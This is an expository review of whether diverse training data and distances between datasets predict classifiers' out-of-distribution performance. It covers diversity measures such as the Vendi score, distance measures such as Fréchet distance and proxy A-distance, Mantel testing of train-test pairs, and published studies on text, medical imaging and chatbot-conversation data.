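# Does diverse training data predict how well a classifier performs on unseen conditions?

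## Spread, distance and the performance gap: what is measured

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or chest X-rays into pneumonia or no pneumonia. Developers train it on labelled examples and then test it on examples they kept out of training. The test is in-distribution if those examples come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one, such as another hospital or website. Scores are usually lower on OOD tests, and the difference is called the performance gap. Many developers assume that varied training data will keep this gap small.

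The gap can be large for detectors of AI-written text. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) reduced each document to 30 linguistic measurements, such as word counts and readability, and trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, to tell human from machine writing. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that are flagged. A detector trained on PAN CLEF, a benchmark of essays, news and fiction, scored 96.94 out of 100 on PAN CLEF's own test set. The same detector scored 67.23 on COLING, a benchmark that mixes student essays, peer reviews, scientific papers, news and at least eight other kinds of text. A detector trained on COLING scored about the same on both benchmarks, with 78.53 on COLING and 78.56 on PAN CLEF.

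As an explanation for this result, Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's wider mix produced a more robust detector, but also that COLING may be the harder test. Training set size is a third possible explanation, since COLING supplied 610,767 documents, about 26 times PAN CLEF's 23,707. A comparison of two corpora cannot separate these explanations.

Losses of this kind are common in other fields. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) ran open-source deepfake detectors on material that circulated in 2024. It reports their AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On average, AUROC was 45% lower for images, 48% lower for audio and 50% lower for video than on the academic datasets used in the original tests. In medicine, Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a top-ranked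 model*, cite a review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on outside data. In their own test, however, a model that detects blood clots in lung scans reached an AUROC of 0.94 on 1,038 patients from their hospital in Dresden.

The idea that diverse training data helps a classifier on unseen conditions combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that more spread within the training set improves OOD performance. If that holds, a diversity measure, which is a number for the spread within one dataset, could predict performance before anyone has seen the new data. The second is that performance drops less when the training set is closer to the test set. Testing this requires a dataset distance, and therefore at least some unlabelled examples from the new source. Spread and closeness don't always go together. Scans from a single hospital may have little spread but still be close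 to those from a neighbouring hospital with the same machine, while a collection from forty hospitals may contain nothing like the scans from a mobile clinic.

### Spread within one dataset

Most modern measures of spread start from embeddings, the lists of numbers a trained model uses to represent images or texts. Two items are similar if their lists point in similar directions. The simplest measure is the average distance over all pairs of items. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) adapted from ecology, is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of distinct items.

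To compute it for n items, choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items, and write the similarities of all pairs into an n × n matrix K. Divide every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of K/n (how strongly the matrix stretches space along each of its own principal directions) are never negative and add up to 1, provided that the similarity function meets a technical condition, positive semidefiniteness. They therefore behave like the shares of species in a population. The Vendi score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy:

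VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), with 0 log 0 counted as 0.

Take four items. If all are alike, K is a block of ones, and K/4 has one eigenvalue of 1 and three of 0. The entropy is 0 and the score is exp(0) = 1. With two pairs of duplicates, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, the entropy is log 2, and the score is 2. With four items that have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is ¼ and the score is 4. Less tidy cases fall in between:

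| Four items | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Three alike, one distinct | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Every pair has similarity 0.5 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 2.93 |
| All distinct | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |

Friedman and Dieng prove that merging identical items and adding up their weights leaves the Vendi Score unchanged, so copying a whole dataset does not raise it. But the score cannot exceed n, the number of items, so a larger dataset can reach a higher score. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to rare items.

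Is it a good measure? Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, approached this by writing down three properties that any diversity measure should have, for a fixed number of items:

- Monotonicity: if some pairwise distances grow and none shrinks, diversity must rise.
- Uniqueness: replacing a duplicate with an item unlike all the others must raise diversity.
- Continuity: diversity must change smoothly with the distances, without jumps.

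They checked fourteen existing measures and found none with all three properties. Average pairwise distance lacks uniqueness, because for sixteen points in a square it is highest with four copies in each corner. The Vendi score has only continuity. In their counterexample, which uses cosine similarity, three points sit on a circle with gaps of 0.6 and 1.4 radians. Moving the last point 0.1 radians further from both others should raise diversity, but the score drops from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens because the eigenvalues treat a direction and its exact opposite as the same axis, and the last point is moving towards the opposite of the first.

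Mironov and Prokhorenkova built two measures that satisfy all three axioms, but both are NP-hard to compute, which makes them impractical for large datasets. For points in Euclidean space, Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, found a measure that also satisfies the axioms and is faster to compute. It places a bump of volume 1 around each point and defines diversity as the volume of the union of the bumps. Exact computation is fast in up to three dimensions, and a randomised method approximates the value in any number of dimensions. The Vendi score breaks the axioms even in Euclidean space. Whether an efficient measure can satisfy all three axioms in general remains open.

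It is less clear how much this matters for real datasets. A fall of 0.025 among three points is small, and a researcher who compares corpora mostly needs the right ordering. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 measures order datasets correctly in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, in which only one aspect of diversity grew: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, or how unrelated the topics were. They then compared each measure's ordering with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order. The Vendi score averaged 0.77 and the best measure, graph entropy, averaged 0.88. Average pairwise distance, the most popular choice, did markedly worse. The results also depended on the embedding, and the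 measures missed differences in topic when they used one that captures writing style.

Su and colleagues also warn against validating a diversity measure by its correlation with task performance, since the measure may be picking up something else that improves performance. Conversely, a measure may track diversity accurately and still not predict OOD performance, because diversity may not improve it.

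### Distance between two datasets

The Fréchet distance compares two datasets through the means μ and covariances Σ of their embeddings (the covariance records how the numbers vary, alone and together):

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one-number embeddings the formula shrinks to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. A dataset with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 thus lies 9 + 1 = 10 from one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced the version for images, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), to compare generated pictures with real ones; its embeddings come from Inception, an image classifier. Other distances work differently: the proxy A-distance, for example, rests on how easily a classifier can tell which dataset an example came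 from.

The Fréchet distance is limited as a predictor because it adds up differences in every direction of the embedding space, whether or not a given classifier uses them. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between computer-generated images and a set of photographs into its 2,048 directions and found that a single one accounted for 24% of the total. That direction ran from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. A classifier that ignores clutter would lose little accuracy from that part of the distance, however large it was.

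The distance is also symmetric, meaning it is the same from PAN CLEF to COLING as from COLING to PAN CLEF. No symmetric distance can explain why the detectors of Pudasaini and colleagues lost 30 points in one direction and none in the other.

### Measuring the loss

The direct way to measure OOD performance is to hold out a whole domain, meaning a body of data with a common origin. The classifier is trained on every source but one, then tested on the one left out. Testing on random examples held out from the pooled data is much easier, but it gives scores that are much too high. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared the two procedures for classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, and found that the random split overstated performance on an unseen dataset by more than 8 points.

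Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two institutions, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by institution alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled test set, and a network could identify the institution from the image more than 99.9% of the time. The institution had become a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general.

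Zech and colleagues then drew samples in which they set the pneumonia rates. When the two training institutions had equal rates, the network did about as well on Indiana's data as on theirs. A tenfold difference in rates raised the score on the training institutions' data without a comparable gain in Indiana. Pooling two sources had added variety, but some of that variety was correlated with the pneumonia label.

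In the same study, the network trained on pooled data had the largest drop in Indiana but still the best score there. Its score fell by 0.116, while the scores of the networks trained on one institution fell from 0.750 to 0.725 (NIH) and from 0.802 to 0.756 (Mount Sinai). Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the ranking of scores there is uncertain. In general, though, more varied training data can widen the gap and improve OOD performance at the same time, so the gap alone can mislead. A reported gap needs a stated starting point, either the classifier's own in-distribution score (the source drop) or the score of a classifier trained in the new domain (the target drop).

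### Twelve pairs from four datasets

To find out whether distance predicts loss, researchers usually take several datasets for the same task, train a classifier on each, and test it on all the others. Four datasets, A to D, give 4 × 3 = 12 ordered train-test pairs. Here are invented figures, with the gap in points of accuracy below the classifier's own in-distribution score:

| Datasets | Distance | Gap, first trains and second tests | Gap, second trains and first tests |
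|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| A, C | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| A, D | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| B, D | 9 | 20 | 11 |
| C, D | 10 | 16 | 14 |

The Spearman correlation between the twelve distances and the twelve gaps is 0.82. This is the ordinary correlation of their ranks, with tied values given their average rank. A straight line fitted to the data has a slope of about 1.6 points of accuracy per unit of distance and an R² of 0.78, which means it explains 78% of the variation in the gaps. By a standard significance test on twelve observations, the probability of a rank correlation this strong arising by chance would be about one in a thousand.

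That test is wrong because the table's twelve pairs are not independent observations. There are only six distances, each used twice. Each dataset also appears in six of the twelve pairs, so one unusual dataset affects half the data. D is far from all the others, and performance is poor in every pair that includes it. Without D, the correlation among the remaining six pairs is 0.36.

The Mantel test allows for the dependence between pairs that share a dataset. Nathan Mantel devised it in 1967 to look for clusters of cancer cases in space and time. As Guillot and Rousset (2011) describe in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, the distances go in one square table and the performance gaps in another, with a row and a column for each dataset, and the correlation between the tables is computed. The dataset names in one table are then shuffled many times, so that each dataset's row and column move together,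 and the correlation is recomputed after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the original. Shuffling the twelve pairs separately would wrongly treat them as independent. Sociologists and economists call the same idea the quadratic assignment procedure. *The Quadratic Assignment Procedure (QAP)*, by Simpson, describes it for data where direction matters, such as exports from one US state to another.

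The four names in the invented example have only 24 possible orders, so p can be calculated exactly. The six orders that leave D in place give correlations between 0.69 and 0.83, and the other eighteen give correlations of at most 0.21. Two of the 24 orders, including the original, reach 0.82, so p is 2/24, or about 0.08, rather than 0.001. With four datasets, p cannot be lower than 1/24, or about 0.042.

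The Mantel test itself can give too many false positives when nearby data points have similar values. Guillot and Rousset simulated pairs of unrelated variables that each varied smoothly over a map. The false positive rate should have been 5%, but it was 25% to 40% under strong smoothness and up to 55% with 200 sites. The partial Mantel test, which tries to correct for geographical distance, barely helped. Similar inflation is likely with datasets that come in families, such as several corpora scraped from one website, because members of a family tend to have similar distances and similar gaps.

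Spread is even harder to test this way. Four training sets give only four pairs of Vendi score and average gap, and a correlation over four points is very weak evidence.

### Size, labels and difficulty

A correlation that remains significant under the Mantel test may still reflect something other than spread or distance. The most obvious possibility is dataset size, since varied datasets are often large, as COLING is. Researchers usually control for this by cutting all training sets to the same size before comparing them. More data does not always help, however. *Sound Effects Dataset Unification With the Universal Category System* (2026) merged several sound collections into one training set, and the classifier trained on it scored 3 to 4 points lower on each source's test than a classifier trained on that source alone.

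Noisy labels are one suspected cause of that result. They can teach a classifier the wrong thing during training, or count its correct answers as errors during testing. When Hahlbohm and colleagues rechecked 17 apparent false alarms from their clot detector, five turned out to be real clots that the original labelling had missed. Labelling conventions may also differ from place to place. In the pneumonia study, curators labelled the Indiana images by hand from the written reports, rule-based software labelled the NIH's, and a language-processing model trained on 405 hand-labelled reports labelled Mount Sinai's. Part of the apparent gap between hospitals could come from these differences in labelling.

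Test sets also differ in difficulty. The AI-text detector trained on PAN CLEF scored 29.7 points lower on COLING, but the detector trained on COLING scored only 78.53 there. About 18 of the 29.7 points would therefore have been lost even with COLING training data. The other 11 or so combine the mismatch between the corpora with the effect of COLING's training set being 26 times larger. Comparing several training sets of equal size on the same test set removes both problems but requires many more training runs.

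## Distances between text domains and the loss of accuracy

Theory supports the expectation that a classifier loses less accuracy on a dataset closer to its training data. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) considered a classifier that learns from labelled examples in one domain, the source, and is applied to another, the target, where only unlabelled examples are available. They proved an upper limit on its error in the target domain that rises with the distance between the two domains. Most early tests of this idea used text, which divides easily into domains such as news, email and product reviews.

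### An upper limit on the target error

For a classifier h that answers yes or no, and leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target examples that h gets wrong. The middle term, d(S, T), is a divergence between the two domains that needs no labels. It depends on the family of classifiers that h comes from, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of source examples and some share of target examples. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs in the family. If some pair disagrees on 5% of source texts and 45% of target texts, d is at least 0.8. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach.

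To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of d, their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*. With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 0.3 and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most 5 + 15 + 4 = 24%.

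An upper limit on target error does not imply that the error rises with distance. Suppose a classifier with a source error of 5% meets three target domains at divergences of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and λ is 5% each time. The limits are 20%, 40% and 60%. If the actual errors are 10%, 8% and 6%, the limit holds in all three cases, yet the error falls as the distance grows. The divergence describes the worst pair of classifiers in the family, and a trained classifier may be far from that worst case. The limit can also be too loose to be useful. When Ben-David and colleagues moved a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews from books or DVDs to clothing, the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. More distant sources did produce higher target errors in their experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

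A distance between unlabelled texts cannot capture the last term, λ. In the extreme case, both domains contain the same texts with reversed labels. The divergence is then 0, but every classifier's source and target errors add up to 1, so a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong. More realistically, two teams of annotators may follow different rules. When λ is large, no classifier in the family does well in both domains, and training on the source alone is unlikely to work well on the target. Estimating λ requires labelled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough of it would not need to adapt a source classifier. They treated λ as negligible for product reviews because positive and negative words mean much the same for every kind of product. Forecasting accuracy from a distance alone also assumes that λ is negligible.

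### Proxy A-distance

Computing the divergence exactly is intractable even for linear classifiers, so researchers estimate it with a second classifier. They collect equal numbers of unlabelled texts from the two domains, mark each text with its origin, and train a classifier to tell the origins apart. If e is its error rate on held-out texts, the proxy A-distance is

PAD = 2(1 − 2e).

| Accuracy of the domain classifier | e | PAD |
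|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 63% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.96 |

Some papers use 1 − 2e instead, which halves every value and leaves correlations unchanged. PAD is at most as large as the divergence in the bound, because a better domain classifier might exist. Substituting PAD for that divergence therefore gives no guarantee about the target error.

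The formula goes back to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, four years before the bound in its later form. Their experiment also shows how a small distance can mislead. They trained a part-of-speech tagger, a program that assigns each word its grammatical category, on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They ran it with three ways of turning words into numbers:

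| Representation of the words | PAD | Error of the domain classifier | Tagging error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features, about 3 million | 1.796 | 5% | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 numbers | 0.223 | 44% | 56.1% |
| 200 numbers chosen to align the domains | 0.211 | 45% | 21.6% |

The random projection brought the two corpora almost as close together as the aligned projection did, but the tagger made more than twice as many mistakes with it. The random projection had removed the information that separates finance from biomedicine, along with much of what separates nouns from verbs. The bound accounts for this because it includes the loss on the source data, which was also high with the random projection. A distance alone does not account for the lost information, so distances computed with different embeddings are hard to compare.

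### Twelve measures on three tasks

Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, tested how well such distances track actual losses. They compared twelve measures on three tasks: part-of-speech tagging, named-entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations) and sentiment classification. For each task, they trained a model on each domain and tested it on all the domains. Each model was a version of DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, with one layer added for the task. The tagging and named-entity tasks had eight domains each and the sentiment task had five, which gives 56 + 56 + 20 = 132 ordered pairs of different training and test domains, which the paper rounds to 130. They then correlated each measure with the drop in performance.

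Several of the measures compare word frequencies. The Jensen-Shannon divergence starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)), where P(w) and Q(w) are the frequencies of word w in the two domains. This is undefined if a word occurs in P and never in Q. The Jensen-Shannon version avoids the problem by comparing both domains with their average M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

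The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of two domains, calculated with base-2 logarithms, ranges from 0 when the frequencies are identical to 1 when the domains have no words in common. For example, if the vocabulary contains only "plot" and "battery", and film reviews use them in the ratio 9 to 1 while camera reviews use them in the ratio 1 to 9, the divergence is 0.53.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works on embeddings. It maps every embedding into a space with many more dimensions, averages each domain there, and takes the distance between the two averages. No one has to carry out the mapping, because a kernel function k(x, y), a similarity score for two embeddings, is enough:

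MMD² = average k within the first domain + average k within the second − 2 × average k across the two.

The mapping lets MMD detect differences that ordinary averages miss. For example, if the embeddings are single numbers, −1 and 1 in the first domain and 0 and 0 in the second, both domains have a mean of 0. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2), the average kernel value is 0.57 within the first domain, 1 within the second and 0.61 between them, so MMD² is about 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35.

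These are the correlations with the performance drop for eight of the twelve measures:

| Measure | Tagging | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Rényi divergence (a relative of Kullback-Leibler) | 0.392 | 0.382 | 0.716 |
| Share of target vocabulary found in the source | −0.437 | −0.457 | −0.568 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
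| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
| CORAL (difference between covariances) | 0.349 | 0.484 | 0.267 |
| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

Vocabulary share measures similarity, so its negative correlation is expected. A different measure ranks first on each task. Kashyap and colleagues recommend PAD as a reliable indicator and the Jensen-Shannon divergence as a strong baseline that takes little compute. They advise against cosine distance, which was close to zero on two of the three tasks. Counting shared vocabulary did about as well as PAD, which requires training a neural network for every pair of domains. The results for MMD depend heavily on the kernel. On named entities, the correlation was 0.495 with one kernel and 0.221 with another, and a developer without target labels could not tell which kernel to pick.

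Even the better correlations leave much of the variation in the accuracy drops unexplained. If they are Pearson correlations, PAD explains 18% to 29% of it, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence explains 17% on tagging, 23% on named entities and 50% on sentiment.

### How many domains stand behind 132 pairs

The 132 pairs come from 21 domains, many of them related. Five of the eight tagging domains are sections of one English web corpus, and six of the eight named-entity domains are sections of OntoNotes. Four of the five sentiment domains are categories of product reviews, and the fifth, MR, consists of film reviews. Kashyap and colleagues do not report a Mantel test or any other correction for pairs that share a domain. The sentiment correlations are the highest in the table but are supported by the least data, since a symmetric measure has only ten distinct values for the 20 pairs.

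In the published sentiment scores, classifiers trained on product reviews lost between 13 and 19 points when tested on film reviews, compared with an average of about 4 points between two product categories. A crude "distance" that equals 1 whenever a pair includes the film reviews and 0 otherwise has a correlation of 0.61 with the twenty drops, each measured from the classifier's own in-distribution score. That is higher than PAD's 0.538 and not far below the Jensen-Shannon divergence's 0.709. Most of the measures' success on sentiment may therefore come from the difference between film reviews and product reviews.

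The tagging scores have a different problem, which looks like a copying error. In the published table, the models trained on weblogs and on Yahoo! answers have identical scores, to two decimal places, on seven of the eight test sets and differ by 0.01 on the eighth. The weblog model also scores 95.64 on its own test set in that table but 97.03 in another table of the same paper. If the correlations were computed from these scores, the drops for seven of the 56 tagging pairs are wrong.

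The named-entity scores are as lopsided as those of the AI-text detectors trained on PAN CLEF and COLING. A model trained on CoNLL, a news corpus, had an F1 of 0.90 on news and 0.37 on tweets, a drop of 0.53. A model trained on tweets scored 0.50 on tweets and 0.66 on CoNLL, a gain of 0.16. PAD and the Jensen-Shannon divergence are symmetric, so they cannot account for this difference. Tweets are also the harder test. The news model's score on tweets was 0.53 below its own score on news, but only 0.13 below the tweet model's score on tweets.

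### Datasets that are not separate domains

Kashyap and colleagues suspected that the weak correlations had another cause, which was that a dataset is often not a domain. They checked this with silhouette scores. For a single text, let a be its average distance to the other texts in its own dataset and b its average distance to the texts in the nearest other dataset. The silhouette score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. A score near 1 means that the text is much closer to its own dataset than to any other. A score of 0 means that it is equally close to its own dataset and the nearest other one, and a negative score means that it is closer to the other one.

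Kashyap and colleagues sampled 200 texts per dataset and averaged over five runs. Nearly all the scores were slightly negative. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence they were −0.085 for tagging, −0.064 for named entities and +0.020 for sentiment, and with cosine distance they were between −0.18 and −0.25. A typical sentence in the web corpus was about as close to sentences from another section as to those from its own. A single distance between two such datasets is an average, and some test examples may closely resemble the training data while others are far from anything in it. They recommend defining domains by clustering the embeddings.

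They also point out that the best correlations were higher for sentiment than for tagging. Sentiment was the only task with a positive score for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while they saw no clear clusters for tagging. With three tasks, this is only suggestive. The method may also explain part of the result, because two short texts share few words whatever their origin.

A domain classifier may be able to distinguish datasets with low silhouette scores. A silhouette score uses the whole distance between texts, while the classifier can rely on a single feature that identifies the source. PAD can therefore be close to its maximum for datasets that overlap in almost every other feature.

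### Why earlier taggers were easier to predict

Ten years before the DistilBERT comparison, Van Asch and Daelemans (2010) found much higher correlations on the same kind of task in *Using Domain Similarity for Performance Estimation*. They divided books and periodicals from the British National Corpus into nine subject areas, such as applied science, arts and leisure, which gave 72 ordered pairs. They trained three part-of-speech taggers and compared six measures of word-frequency similarity. The Rényi divergence, with its parameter set to 0.99, performed best, with correlations with tagging accuracy of 0.91, 0.93 and 0.93 for the three taggers. For the most accurate tagger, accuracy differed by 4.93 points between the best and worst pairs, and the 95% prediction interval was on average 1.59 points wide.

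Kashyap and colleagues used the same divergence with the same parameter and found a correlation of 0.392 on tagging. The models probably account for much of the difference. The simplest tagger of 2010 gave each word its most frequent tag in the training data, and gave every unknown word the most common tag overall. Its accuracy depends almost directly on how well the training vocabulary covers the test text, which is close to what a divergence between word frequencies measures. DistilBERT was pretrained on a large body of general text, so it has usually seen the words that are missing from the source data.

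The design of the earlier study also favoured the measure. All nine domains came from one corpus, and a single automatic system had tagged them all, so labelling rules did not vary. Van Asch and Daelemans correlated the divergence with accuracy instead of the drop in accuracy, and they chose the best measure and parameter on the same domain pairs they used to report the correlation.

*Zero-Shot Learning in Named-Entity Recognition with External Knowledge* (Nguyen, Mulvad and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural model that can label types of entity absent from its training data, and tests it across domains such as politics, music and natural science. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between word frequencies explained 19% of the variation in the model's scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.44 with the score. Kashyap and colleagues found a correlation of similar strength, 0.384,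 between the same divergence and the drop in score on named entities.

### Forecasting the drop, and a tag that breaks the forecast

Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, measured how far forecasts of the drop in accuracy were from the actual drop, which a correlation does not show. They built 23 sentiment domains from 21 Amazon categories, Yelp and IMDB, giving 506 ordered pairs, and used eight domains for part-of-speech tagging. For each trained model, they fitted a straight line relating the distance between domains to the drop in accuracy on labelled domains, then used it to forecast the drop on a new domain. Their baseline always forecast the average drop.

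On sentiment, the baseline was off by 5.2 points on average and PAD forecasts by 2.51. Elsahar and Gallé also tried a variant, PAD*, in which the domain classifier takes the sentiment model's internal representation as input instead of the raw text. Differences that the sentiment model has learned to discard should then count for less. PAD* reduced the average error to 2.15 points and the largest error from 8.16 to 4.64. On tagging, where drops were small, PAD was off by 1.24 points, which was worse than the 1.06 of the baseline, which ignores distance. PAD* was off by 0.89.

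The relation between distance and accuracy drop differed between trained models, so the researchers fitted a separate line for each. A correlation over all pairs, as in the study by Kashyap and colleagues, combines these separate relations. Fitting a line requires labelled test sets from several other domains, though about three were enough for acceptable forecasts.

Elsahar and Gallé then put a tag at the start of every review, one for source reviews and another for target reviews. The tag was unrelated to sentiment but made the domains easy to tell apart. PAD rose to its maximum for every pair, and its forecasts became no better than the baseline, with both off by 4.35 points. PAD* did slightly worse, at 4.6, although the tag affected deeper sentiment models less. The most robust method applied a standard correction for overconfidence, then measured how much the model's confidence fell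 on the new domain. Its forecasts were off by 2.81 points.

The tag was artificial, but real corpora contain similar marks, such as placeholders for deleted names. PAD can also approach its maximum without them. *Cross-Project Bug Localization* (2026) studied models that rank source files to find the one responsible for a reported bug. In that study, a linear domain classifier had an accuracy between 0.976 and 0.997 on each of 63 pairs of software projects, which corresponds to a PAD between 1.90 and 1.99. Because these distances are nearly the same, they can explain little of why transfer works better for some pairs than for others.

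### Seven collections of chatbot conversations

Dataset classifiers have also come back into use for conversations with language models. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, collected seven datasets of such conversations, including two releases of WildChat, which records use of a free chatbot, and HH-RLHF, for which the AI company Anthropic paid crowdworkers. They deleted dataset-specific markers, hid the chatbot's replies and trained a linear classifier on embeddings of the remaining text. It identified the right dataset 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. For three of the datasets, accuracy was 72.5%, and restoring the markers raised it to 78.7%. With a hundredth of the training data it was 65.3%, so a PAD value also depends on how much data the domain classifier was trained on.

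Suh and Chang then trained a user model on each dataset. A user model is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation, which developers use to test chatbots. It predicts text and does not classify anything. They scored each model by its loss on real user messages, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the words people wrote. For each of the 21 pairs of datasets, the transfer gap is the extra loss from using the other dataset's model instead of the dataset's own, averaged over both directions. Comparing each loss with that of the dataset's own model removes the difference in difficulty that made the tweets misleading.

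The transfer gap between two datasets tended to be larger when a classifier could tell them apart more accurately. The Pearson correlation was 0.80 for user models built on Llama and 0.86 for those built on Qwen, both families of open language models. The two WildChat releases had the smallest gap, and a classifier could tell them apart with only 63% accuracy.

Suh and Chang give p-values below 0.001, but they use only seven datasets, and HH-RLHF stands apart from the rest as film reviews did in the sentiment data. When the gaps are recalculated from the Qwen models' published scores, the six pairs that include HH-RLHF have the six largest gaps of all 21. The paper's main tables give classifier accuracies for eleven of the other fifteen pairs, and across those eleven the correlation between accuracy and gap is about 0.67. It drops to about 0.2 without the pair formed by the two WildChat releases,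 one of which is an expanded version of the other. The classifier thus identified the very similar and the very different pairs, but its accuracy was a poor guide to the gap for the ten in between.

The relation may also be weaker for ordinary text classifiers than for user models. A user model has to reproduce how people write, including their phrasing and choice of topics, which are the features a dataset classifier uses to identify a text's source. A sentiment classifier can ignore most of these features.

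Suh and Chang's last experiment is better evidence that closeness matters, because they changed the training data themselves. For each target dataset, they pooled conversations from the other six and trained a classifier to separate the target from the pool. They then sampled training sets from the pool, favoring conversations the classifier scored as typical of the target. These sets always gave a lower loss on the target than random samples of the same size. For three of the seven targets, a selected set also beat a random one twice its size.

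Other recent tests measure what a model gains from extra training data instead of what it loses in a new domain. *RADAR* (2026) studies sentiment in Amazon reviews and treats each language as a domain. It trains a small classifier on the target language plus one other language, and ranks distance measures by how well they predict the order of the accuracy gains. *On Correlating Factors for Domain Adaptation Performance* (2025) covers text retrieval, which means finding the documents that answer a query, and is unusual in measuring both spread and closeness. It trains models on automatically generated queries. Gains in the new domain were larger when these queries were more varied in type, and when their types and vocabulary were closer to those of the test data. Gains were smaller for larger document collections, possibly because the generated queries covered less of them, so size may explain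 part of the result here too.

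## Which loss should a distance predict? Seven language tasks

A classifier may score lower on a new domain because the domain is unlike its training data, or because the domain is hard for any classifier. A distance between datasets might well predict a loss caused by mismatch, but there is little reason to expect it to predict one caused by difficulty. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2024) separates these two causes across seven language tasks.

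The four classification tasks are sentiment analysis, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), aspect-based sentiment (finding opinions on particular features, such as a laptop's battery) and question answering, where the model selects its answer from a passage. In the three generation tasks, the model writes text, such as a summary. Every domain was used for both training and testing. With 21 models, this gave more than 14,000 domain shifts, each being one model's move from one domain to another. Some models were fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples from the source domain. Others were large language models that were given only a few labelled examples in the prompt.

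### Source drop, target drop and in-domain difference

Let SS be the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, ST the score of the same model on the target domain, and TT the score of a model trained and tested on the target. Calderon and colleagues define three quantities:

- Source drop: SD = SS − ST
- Target drop: TD = TT − ST
- In-domain difference: IDD = SS − TT

Adding the last two gives (TT − ST) + (SS − TT) = SS − ST, so SD = TD + IDD. The source drop is the target drop plus the difference in difficulty between the two domains.

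Their example has a model that scores 90 on its own domain, A, and 75 on each of two others, B and C:

| Shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | 20 |

The source drop is 15 points on both B and C. Training on B would have recovered 5 of the points lost there. On C, the model trained on A beats the one trained on C, so the whole loss comes from C being harder.

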